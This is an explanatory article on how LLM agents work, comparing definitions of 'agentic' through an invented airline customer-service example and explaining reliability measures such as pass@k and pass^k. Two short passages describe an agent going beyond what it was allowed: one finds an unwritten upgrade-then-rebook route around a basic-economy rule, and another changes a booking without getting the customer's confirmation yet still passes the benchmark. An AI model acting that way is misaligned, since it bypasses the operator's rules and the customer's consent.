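# What counts as agentic in LLM systems, and what more open-ended agency costs in reliability

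## The parts of an LLM agent and how they run

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a larger program that lets the model's text set off actions, such as a web search, a database query, an edit to a file or a booking. IEEE's *Agentic AI* dates the current form to 2023, when models became reliable enough at requesting functions, and could take in enough text at once, to direct a whole task. Agents now write software, handle customer service and review scientific literature. As they have spread, people have come to apply the word "agentic" to anything from a chatbot that looks up one document to a program that works unattended for days.

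Verbs such as "choose" and "plan" are shorthand when applied to a model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that an agent "plans" when its output would count as planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about the agent's understanding or intent.

### From a model call to a tool call

In a single call, software combines instructions and the user's text into a prompt and converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model takes these tokens and generates new ones, which the software converts back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the earlier conversation again with every call because the prompt is the model's only input.

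The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one call can use, input and output together. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 500 pages, according to *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's newest models have a window of a million tokens. Tool descriptions and tool results take up room in the window alongside the conversation. A bigger window can hold more, but accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. This effect is called "context rot".

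A model that only emits text cannot look up a fare. To make this possible, a developer lists functions in the prompt, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. Instead of answering, the model can then emit a structured request called a tool call, such as a flight search with two airports and a date. The software around the model, called the scaffold, reads the request, runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own and receives only the function's description and its result. The model therefore cannot independently check whether the function did what its description says. The scaffold controls whether a request runs at all, so permission checks naturally belong there.

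Many writers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) uses the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness builds prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools, memory and planning modules. The single word "scaffold" can cover both. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, one Claude model tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together.

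### The agent loop

One tool call gives a lookup. An agent comes from repeating the exchange:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
repeat:
    output = model(context)            # choose an action
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run(output)           # the scaffold acts
        context = context + output + result   # observe
    else:
        show output to the user; stop
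    if the step limit is reached: stop
```

The context starts with the goal. On each pass, the model either requests a tool or writes a message. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it and adds the request and result to the context, so the next call includes everything that has happened so far. If it writes a message, the loop ends and control returns to the user. Bolin notes that this message may be a question rather than the finished answer. Claude's API labels each response with a reason for stopping, and the reasons include a refusal and reaching the output limit as well as a normal finish, so an agent that has stopped may not have completed the task.

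The loop is usually traced to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a prompting method. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) of past observations and actions, and picks its next action from a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct expands the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it. When answering questions using Wikipedia, the model could also search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. A limit of five or seven steps, depending on the question set, kept it from running indefinitely.

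The results, from a 2022 Google model, were mixed. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with actions but no thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% that the same model reached by reasoning without tools. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of failures by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47% with ReAct, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

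The source of the gains is also in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) traced ALFWorld performance to the similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Agents still use the loop, but developers now train models directly on multi-step planning and tool use, so worked examples matter much less.

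The pseudocode has no line for planning. The model can plan in its output, as in a ReAct thought that splits the goal into parts. It can also plan through a tool, such as `update_plan` in Codex, which lets it write down and revise a task list. Or a developer can add a separate planning module to the scaffold.

During a run, an agent's context serves as its memory, and it keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers and so use up the context window. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the accumulated context with a shorter stand-in once it passes a threshold. Persistent memory is stored outside the window, often in ordinary files. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model uses tool calls to request that the application read or write these files.

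### Five systems and one airline customer

The invented airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient example. It has 300 flights between 20 US cities, and a simulated customer chats with the customer-service agent being tested. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), prints the airline's rules in full.

Suppose a customer has paid $189 for an economy seat on the 6 a.m. flight from Philadelphia to New York on 17 May. She wants to switch to the same flight on 16 May, which costs $122, and get the $67 difference back. The rules allow this for economy tickets as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. Customers with "basic economy" tickets cannot change flights. The refund must go to a gift card or credit card already in her profile. The agent must list the details and get her explicit yes before making any change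 to the database. The booking software does not check the rules on flight changes, so the agent must apply them correctly.

System A is a single model call. The customer describes her problem and the model replies. It can explain how airlines usually treat fare differences, or draft an email for her to send. It has no access to her booking, today's fares or this airline's rules, so anything it states about this airline's policy is a guess.

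System B adds document retrieval. Before the call, a search program finds the passages on flight changes and pastes them into the prompt. She can now learn from the reply that economy tickets can be changed and where the refund may go, but she still has to make the change herself.

System C is a workflow, in which code fixes the order of steps and calls the model at set points. The code asks for the customer's user and reservation numbers, and a model call extracts the new date from her message. Code then fetches the reservation, checks the cabin class, searches for the flight and calculates the fare difference. A second model call writes the offer. The code waits for her to accept, then updates the booking. If she asks for something the programmer did not foresee, the workflow passes her to a human.

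System D runs the agent loop. The model receives the airline's rules as text, together with 13 tools that include searching for flights, changing a reservation, cancelling it, doing sums and transferring the customer to a person. It chooses each action, up to a limit in *τ-bench* of 30, including messages to the customer. On a simple request it may go through the same steps as System C, but safeguards that System C enforces in code, such as the confirmation step, are only instructions in System D's prompt. If the model fails to follow the instruction to get confirmation, the change still goes through. *τ-bench* could miss this failure because its scoring mainly compares the final database with the correct one, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can act without the customer's consent and still pass.

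The extra freedom is useful when the ticket is basic economy. System C refuses the change and stops. In *τ-bench*'s sample conversation, the agent declines the change and suggests cancelling and rebooking. An agent that reads the rules closely might find another way. Any passenger may pay to move to a higher cabin before the first flight, and an economy passenger may change flights, so the customer could upgrade first and then change the date. Nobody wrote that route down, and although it would probably please the customer, the airline may be less happy with it.

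System E extends the case over days. The airline quotes five to seven business days for refunds on cancelled bookings, and a refund on a changed flight might well take as long. The agent makes the change and saves a note with the reservation number, the $67, the card and a date to check for the refund. On that date, the scaffold starts a new session. As in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session would begin with a fresh context window, and written files would carry knowledge across. The model reads the note, checks the payment history and either tells the customer that the money has arrived or, if it hasn't, hands the case to a person. The airline may have cancelled the flight in the meantime, and any mistake in the original note will still be there.

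### Open-endedness, difficulty and length

Open-endedness is how much a scaffold lets the model decide its method, its permitted actions and when to stop. The five systems compare as follows.

| System | Who sets the steps | What it can change | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: single call | Nobody; there is one step | Nothing | The reply |
| B: call with retrieval | Code | Nothing | The reply |
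| C: workflow | Code | The booking, at one point in the sequence | The last line of the sequence |
| D: model-directed loop | The model | Bookings, at any point | The model's last message, or the action limit |
| E: loop with persistent memory | The model, over several sessions | Bookings and its own notes | The model's judgement that the case is closed, or a limit in the scaffold |

Difficulty and length are properties of the task, so they stay the same whether System C or System D does it. A task is difficult when the right answer takes a lot of knowledge or judgement, and long when it takes many steps or would take a skilled person many hours. For example, moving 40 passengers from one flight to another under a single rule is long but easy, while working out how one customer may split a fare between a travel certificate, a credit card and three gift cards is short but harder.

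Published evidence often does not separate these. Barres and colleagues build telephone-support tasks by combining small faults, such as airplane mode left on, and use the number of faults as a proxy for difficulty because each one adds steps. Lower success on tasks with more faults could come from the extra steps or from harder diagnosis. *τ-bench* describes its tasks as "open-ended", meaning that customers' requests vary widely, but the tools and the action limit stay the same. A popular measure of progress, which Reid and colleagues reproduce, rates agents by how long their tasks take human professionals, but software tasks that take a person a day also tend to be harder than ten-minute ones.

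Autonomy, meaning how far the system acts without a person's approval, is also a separate property. An airline could require a supervisor to approve every booking change in System D, and the model would still choose the steps leading to that change.

Of the five systems, C and D can be given the same request from the same customer, so comparing them varies the open-endedness while keeping the task the same. Going from D to E adds persistent memory and usually a longer task, so either could cause a higher failure rate in E.

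Systems A to E raise two questions. The first is which of them count as agentic. Reid and colleagues, for example, require the loop and so exclude System C, but other definitions exclude different systems. The second is how much reliability drops from C to E, where reliability means succeeding consistently over repeated attempts.

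## Competing definitions and what each includes or leaves out

Researchers were arguing about the word "agent" long before language models. In 1994 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of the word, cites the remark in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups.

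Older textbook definitions of an agent were very broad. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 definition, reprinted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so it includes thermostats. Definitions written for LLM systems are narrower, but they use different criteria. Some list the parts a system must have, and others depend on who controls its next step. Several rate systems by degree instead of sorting them into agents and non-agents. A few reserve the term "agentic AI" for teams of agents.

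### Definitions by parts

Weng (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early description of an agent as a language model that acts as the controller, supported by planning, memory and tool use. Planning means splitting a large task into subgoals and reviewing past actions to correct mistakes. Short-term memory is the contents of the context window. Long-term memory is an outside store, often a database that holds passages as lists of numbers and retrieves those closest to a query. Tools let the model run code and get information it did not learn in training, such as current information.

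Weng was describing what people were building in mid-2023 and did not offer the list as a test of what counts as an agent. Used that way, it would exclude any system without an external memory store. But a program whose code calls a planning prompt, then a memory store, then a search tool, in the same order every time, would pass because it has all the parts, even though the model doesn't choose the steps.

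Willison gives a shorter definition, that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He includes the goal because the loop has to end. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in products such as Claude Code another model may set the goal for a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job. To people who insist that agents need memory, he replies that the loop already has short-term memory, since earlier steps stay in the conversation, and that developers can add tools for long-term memory, as Anthropic's memory tool does. His reply doesn't address the quality of that memory, and an agent with a note-writing tool may still write bad notes. His definition doesn't require planning, human approval or the power to change anything, so a loop that can only search Wikipedia is an agent.

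Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an agent as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, without even requiring tools. An agent is defined by its instructions, and developers can swap the underlying model. Weber wanted a small unit for describing whole architectures, and concedes that "LLM agent" would be a more precise name for it. This definition does not distinguish an agent from an ordinary model call. Weber instead draws distinctions between architectures, such as "router-worker", in which one model call identifies the request and passes it to a specialised component. This approach suits a survey of software designs, but it is little help in finding out whether agents are less reliable than other programs that use a model.

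### Definitions by control of the next step

In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang write that some customers used "agent" for a fully independent system that runs for long periods, while others used it for a program that follows set steps. They call all of these "agentic systems" but distinguish workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the path through the model calls and tools. In an agent, the model directs its own process and its use of tools. A workflow and an agent can use the same model and tools and take the same number of steps.

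Authors draw the line between workflows and autonomous systems in different places. Schluntz and Zhang, at Anthropic, class the orchestrator-workers design as a workflow. In this design, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other model calls. Weber notes that some authors call the same design autonomous because a model determines how many calls take place. A coding product in which a model decides which files need changing and sends each one to a worker is therefore a workflow under the first definition and an autonomous system under the second.

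Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents, rates programs from zero to three stars in *What are agents?* by how much control the model has over what runs. A program gets no stars if the model's output has no effect on what runs next, one if the output picks between branches, and two if it picks a function and its inputs or determines whether a loop continues. It gets three if the model can start another agent or write code that defines its own tools.

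Hugging Face calls this a continuous spectrum, but it has not rated the levels consistently. Its *Agents Course documentation* has nearly the same table, credited to the same guide, but gives the loop three stars. The scale also leaves out the consequences of a model's choices. A model that picks between two email templates gets one star, and so does a model that decides whether to grant or refuse a refund.

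OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires both control and independence. The model has to manage how the task is carried out and recognise when it is complete, and it can stop and hand control back to the user if it fails. It also needs tools for both gathering information and taking action. OpenAI explicitly excludes simple chatbots, single-turn models and classifiers. The guide lists a model, tools and instructions as an agent's core components, but not memory.

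OpenAI's *Building agents* defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and tools to take action on the user's behalf, but omits the practical guide's condition about controlling execution. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* adds planning and adapting in the middle of a task. A fixed workflow with write access could therefore count as an agent under *Building agents*, but it fails the practical guide's definition. Willison called OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion over the word "agent" that he knew of.

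### Definitions by degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
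- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if designed for a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach a long way ahead.

One example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the results. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching itself.

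Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they say corresponds mostly to directness of impact. They conclude that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but act only inside the factory and only on the product they are making. This conclusion fits awkwardly with a scale that has no cut-off, since a robot that acts directly towards a set objective should score above zero on at least two of the four characteristics. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a first catalogue of agents by Casper and colleagues, adopted the four characteristics as the source of the risks particular to agentic systems.

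OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes agentic systems as able to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint this sentence. The quoted clause is about open-endedness. Consistency and duration are matters of degree, but the sentence sets no minimum for either, and it does not mention tools or memory.

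Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven such definitions and extract four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** runs from total dependence on a person to no oversight at all. They adapted the levels from those for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** combines how much the system can change with where it acts. The setting may be a simulation, the real world by way of human intermediaries, or the physical world directly. Limited influence in the physical world gets the same level, 3, as intermediate influence through intermediaries.
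- **Goal complexity** starts from having no goal. At level 3 the system breaks a goal into subgoals, and at level 5 it can generate goals of its own.
- **Generality** runs from one speciality to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

A system's levels on the four dimensions make up its "agentic profile". AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, in the same order. It therefore scores higher than AlphaGo on everything but autonomy, partly because people read its answers and act on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. Adding tools to a model can change its profile, so a profile describes a deployment. Memory is not a separate dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as raising goal complexity, because it lets actions build on one another over time.

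Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the person's role alone. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in for failures and risky actions, and an observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency stop. Their examples include OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, for the collaborator role and the coding agent Devin for the approver role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for companies' internal agents and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones. The levels are a clean measure of autonomy but provide very little information about how a system works.

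*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines agents by five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Temporal coherence means staying logically consistent across memory, context and intent.

### "Agentic AI" as a group of agents

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota et al., 2025) uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for coordinated groups of agents. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, cites that paper and lists orchestrated collaboration between agents as a main characteristic of agentic AI. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* makes much the same distinction. In it, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed, while agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break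 down tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with little supervision.

This usage is far from universal. Weber finds that some authors use "agentic AI" as an umbrella term that includes single agents, and others as a synonym for multi-agent systems. The usage also ties having several agents to doing substantial work, though a system can have one without the other. In an example from OpenAI's practical guide, a manager agent coordinates a trivial job by passing the word "hello" to three translation agents, for Spanish, French and Italian. A single coding agent, by contrast, may work for hours.

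The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, February 2026) compares existing definitions by mapping their features onto the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to a trade-press report, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources cite objectives and outputs, but only 4 cite data and input. Autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often but not always, and inference is often only implied.

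The features shared by all eighteen definitions do not distinguish agents from other AI systems. Under the OECD's definition, every AI system, including a spam filter, has objectives and produces outputs. The framework also has no category for tool use, planning or memory, so we cannot tell from the count how many definitions require them.

### Turning a definition into a test

Anyone who compiles a list of agents has to decide what goes on it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 deployed products and published their entry rules. They took their agency criteria from Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues, and required a product to meet all four:

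- **Autonomy:** at least the intermediate level, at which the system does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity:** pursuing high-level objectives through long-term planning. In practice the system must be reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls and must accept a task without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools.
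- **Generality:** handling under-specified instructions and adapting to new, related tasks.

Memory is among the 45 facts that Staufer and colleagues recorded for each product, but they did not require it.

The Index's practical criteria are much weaker than the ideas behind them. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective, but an agent pursuing it would need far more than three tool calls. An airline agent makes three by looking up a customer, a reservation and a flight. Staufer and colleagues could hardly have avoided a numerical threshold like this, because they worked from public documents and demos and did not test how the products behaved. But a product's inclusion in the Index is not evidence that it can plan over a long task.

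For the autonomy criterion, Staufer and colleagues equate Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level with Feng and colleagues' collaborator role. But a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the user, whereas at the intermediate level the system does most of the work and asks about the important decisions. Feng and colleagues' consultant role looks like a closer match. A browser agent that leaves half the clicks to its user could qualify as a collaborator but fall short of the intermediate level.

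Thirteen of the index's 30 entries are enterprise platforms, typically workflow builders that allow agentic actions inside individual steps. Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure on each platform. A company could build only fixed workflows on a platform that the index lists as an agent.

### The definitions side by side

In the table, "degree" means that a system rates higher the more it has of the property, with no minimum. The last column applies each definition to the five airline systems: a single model call (A), a call with retrieved documents (B), a fixed workflow (C), a model-directed loop (D) and a loop that runs over several days with persistent memory (E).

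| Definition | Tool use | Planning | Long-horizon planning | Memory | Autonomy | Write access | Airline systems that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | No | No | No | No | No | No | A to E |
| Weng | Yes | Yes | No | Short- and long-term | Named, not defined | No | E |
| Willison | Yes | No | No | Context only | No | No | D, E |
| Anthropic, "agent" | Yes | No | No | No | Model controls steps | No | D, E |
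| Hugging Face | From two stars | No | No | No | Degree of control | No | No cut-off; D and E highest |
| OpenAI, practical guide | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | D, E |
| Chan and colleagues | No | Degree | Degree | No | Degree | Degree | No cut-off; E highest |
| OpenAI, 2023 *Practices* | No | No | Action over an "extended" period | No | Behaviour not set in advance | Must act | E; D doubtful |
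| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Degree | Degree | Degree | Degree | Degree | Degree | No cut-off; order varies by dimension |
| Feng and colleagues | No | Degree | No | No | Degree | No | No cut-off; C and D can tie |
| Lassiter and Bent | Degree | Degree | No | Degree | Degree | Degree | No cut-off; E highest |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | As needed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Must act | None |
| Staufer and colleagues | Three calls | Yes | Named; three calls suffice | Recorded only | Intermediate | Yes | D, E |

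System A can only write text, so most definitions exclude it. Weber includes it because it takes a prompt and responds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give it a modest profile like ChatGPT-3.5's, since the customer may send the email it drafts. It would rank higher on generality than System C, which handles only flight changes.

Weber says the model plays no part in retrieval like System B's, so the model is not using a tool. If the model could choose its own searches and repeat them, the system would count as an agent under Willison's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI's practical guide and the Index would still exclude it, because it could not change a booking.

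System C, the workflow, is the hardest to classify. Anthropic would call it an agentic system but not an agent. The Index would exclude it, even though it changes a real booking, because the Index requires the model to choose its tools and in System C code chooses them. Hugging Face would give it no stars if the model only extracts a date and writes the offer, but one star if the model also judges whether the workflow can handle a request, since that judgment picks a branch. On Feng and colleagues' scale, System C could tie with System D, because the scale covers who approves an action, not who picks the next step, and in both systems the customer approves the change before it happens.

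System D is an agent under every definition based on control. It does not fit Weng's formula because it has no long-term memory. Whether it meets OpenAI's 2023 characterisation depends on whether a chat capped at 30 actions counts as an "extended period". System D also meets the Index's four agency criteria, if the booking database counts as a computer it can write to. But Staufer and colleagues would not have listed it, because a separate rule limits the Index to general-purpose products.

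System E also keeps notes and works over several days, which is enough to meet Weng's definition. Only the OECD's definition of "agentic AI" still excludes it, because that definition requires a group of agents and System E has one. The airline could bring System E much closer to that definition by adding a second agent to check the notes, without changing the customer's $67 refund.

### The narrow and the demanding reading

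Many of these disagreements reflect two everyday meanings of "agent". In the less demanding one, an agent is a system that uses tools and plans a little. Masterman and colleagues (2024), whose definition Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint, define an agent as a language-model system that can plan and act towards goals over several iterations. In the more demanding one, an agent must plan over long tasks and remember what it has learned. Few written definitions require both long tasks and memory. Weng requires memory but sets no task length, while OpenAI's 2023 characterisation specifies long tasks without requiring memory.

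The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came close to requiring both in an October 2025 podcast interview that Willison records. Karpathy wanted people to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and complained that the systems of the time lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected the problems to take about a decade to solve. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Both men had Claude Code and Codex in mind and disagreed about how good they were, but much of the disagreement came from how they defined "agent", since Willison agreed that human replacements with continual learning would not arrive in 2025.

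Under the narrow reading, a system is agentic if its scaffold lets the model's output determine the next step. A reader can check this by inspecting the scaffold, and the answer does not change when the model improves. This definition includes some very simple systems. The sample code in OpenAI's practical guide builds a "weather agent" with a single tool, and another sample runs an agent on the question of what the capital of the USA is, which needs no tool. Both count as agents because of what their scaffolds permit, regardless of what happens in a particular run.

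One argument for the demanding reading is that memory and how long a system can keep working matter in practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that models which remember only a single episode are severely limited in pursuing long-term goals. An airline considering leaving refunds to System E for a week needs to know what it can remember and whether it can keep working that long.

But length is a property of the task, so under the demanding reading System E might be an agent when it follows a refund for a week but not when it answers one simple question. What counts as "long" also changes over time, because a task that was hard for a model in 2023 may be routine for one in 2026. It seems better to use "agent" in the narrow sense and to describe horizon and memory separately.

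### A threshold, a scale or a different word

The main argument for a threshold is that it helps people communicate. Willison argues that jargon works only when speakers are confident they share a definition, and that people who build LLM software now mostly share one for "agent". Lassiter and Bent add that researchers without shared criteria may test very different systems under one name, which makes their results hard to compare or reproduce. They also cite a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which users hesitated to give agents instructions because they could not tell how far the agents would go.

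The Index's threshold of three tool calls is arbitrary, since nothing special happens at the third, but so are most useful cut-offs. A more serious problem is that the agreement Willison describes covers only one group of people. He expects business people to use "agent" to mean a replacement for staff, and policy bodies such as the OECD have settled on yet another definition.

Chan and colleagues prefer a scale because so many disciplines define agency differently that a yes-or-no definition invites confusion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer one for regulation, because a single category would put the same rules on a program that executes a set workflow and one that acts independently. Those rules would either burden the simpler program needlessly or leave gaps in the regulation of the independent one.

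Systems are hard to rank on these scales, however. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but lower on the other three dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no weights for combining the four. They acknowledge that researchers still need consistent ways to measure the dimensions. Chan and colleagues likewise do not say how much planning would offset a lack of directness. People also tend to turn scales into thresholds when they have to use them. Staufer and colleagues, for example, took two graded schemes and chose a cutoff level for each.

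Others prefer to avoid the word "agent". In August 2025 Willison still called it "infuriatingly vague" and accepted it only with a prefix, as in "asynchronous coding agent". Six weeks later he adopted his present definition. In May 2026 he saved a remark by Boris Mann that having "11 AI agents" means about as much as having 11 browser tabs. Legal definitions are another reason for caution. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how a system is built.

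Some critics also object on moral grounds that talk of AI agency is a myth that hides the people responsible. Chan and colleagues see the same danger, but argue that people who rule out machine agency from the start will not notice when they hand over their own. Humans can remain responsible even if machines have agency, just as an employer can be liable for harm that a negligently hired employee causes.

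Weber's survey suggests that vendors use "agent" more consistently than critics allow, which is some evidence for keeping the word. In a sample of 22 systems, vendors' labels matched differences in design. "Copilot" usually meant a model that routes requests to narrow functions of a host application while the user confirms each step. The newer label "agent" was used for systems in which the model plans several steps and the user sees only the outcome. The sample is small and illustrative, and it relies heavily on vendors' documents.

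A workable compromise is to reserve "agentic system" for systems in which a model's outputs lead to actions over more than one step, and to divide these into workflows and model-directed agents, much as Anthropic does. Autonomy, memory and task length then need to be described separately. Like most of the scales, this approach does not produce a single ranking.

### Which reliability results count

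The choice of definition also determines which experiments count as evidence about agents. In the *ReAct* experiments with Wikipedia, the model ran in a loop and chose its own searches. The results would count under Willison's and Anthropic's definitions, but not under those in OpenAI's practical guide or the Index, because the model could not change anything outside its own context. *τ-bench*, the airline test, meets the requirement for write access, but each conversation is independent of the others, so a reader who follows Weng would exclude its results. A reader who reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents would exclude them too.

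The choice of definition can by itself produce a conclusion about reliability. If a study averages reliability over all "agentic systems" in Anthropic's wide sense, the average depends on the share of fixed workflows in the sample. It could rise because developers built more workflows, even if no model-directed agent improved. If a study instead counts only systems that work for hours and keep memories as agents, all its agents have long tasks, while the simpler systems it compares them with have short ones. A lower success rate among the agents could then come entirely from task length.

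Some definitions include reliability. The Index requires a system to be "reliably capable" of its three tool calls. OpenAI's practical guide describes characteristics that let an agent act reliably and consistently, and the 2023 characterisation requires actions that "consistently" contribute to goals. Read strictly, these wordings would not count a loop that fails half the time as an agent. Anyone who wants to measure how much open-endedness reduces reliability therefore needs a definition that doesn't require success.

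Shared test suites help only partly. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on which Kapoor and colleagues (2025) run agents through nine benchmarks with common evaluation software. Lassiter and Bent object that each benchmark measures a specific skill, such as competitive programming, rather than a component of agency. A low score therefore does not show whether memory, planning or control of the next step was at fault.

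A reliability result is easier to use when the researchers state who decides the order of the steps, which tools can make changes, what persists between sessions, who approves actions and how long the task is. Readers can then apply whichever definition they like. Willison, Anthropic and OpenAI's practical guide all draw the line between agentic and non-agentic systems between Systems C and D, which is also the comparison that isolates open-endedness.

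## How reliability is measured and how it has moved against accuracy

If the airline were choosing between two versions of System D, it would probably look first at accuracy, the share of test requests that each version handles correctly. But accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show whether a customer who failed to get a change on Monday would have got it on Tuesday. It also counts a clumsy refusal and a wrongly cancelled booking as one failure each. Researchers have proposed other measures to cover these gaps, many of which require running the same task several times.

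### Repeating the same task

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. *τ-bench* (Yao et al.) introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and expects the same treatment as everyone else. Neither measure tracks how errors build up over the steps of one long task.

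To estimate them, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*:

```
pass@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = average over tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6. At *k* = 1 both measures equal accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

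On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

Two invented agents show the extremes. Agent X always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent Y has an 80% chance of solving each task. The last row of the table uses outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

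| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The airline could tolerate X's errors once it had learned which requests cause them, because it could send those requests to staff. This wouldn't work with Y, which can fail on any type of request. A programmer with good tests would prefer Y, since five tries would almost always include one that works.

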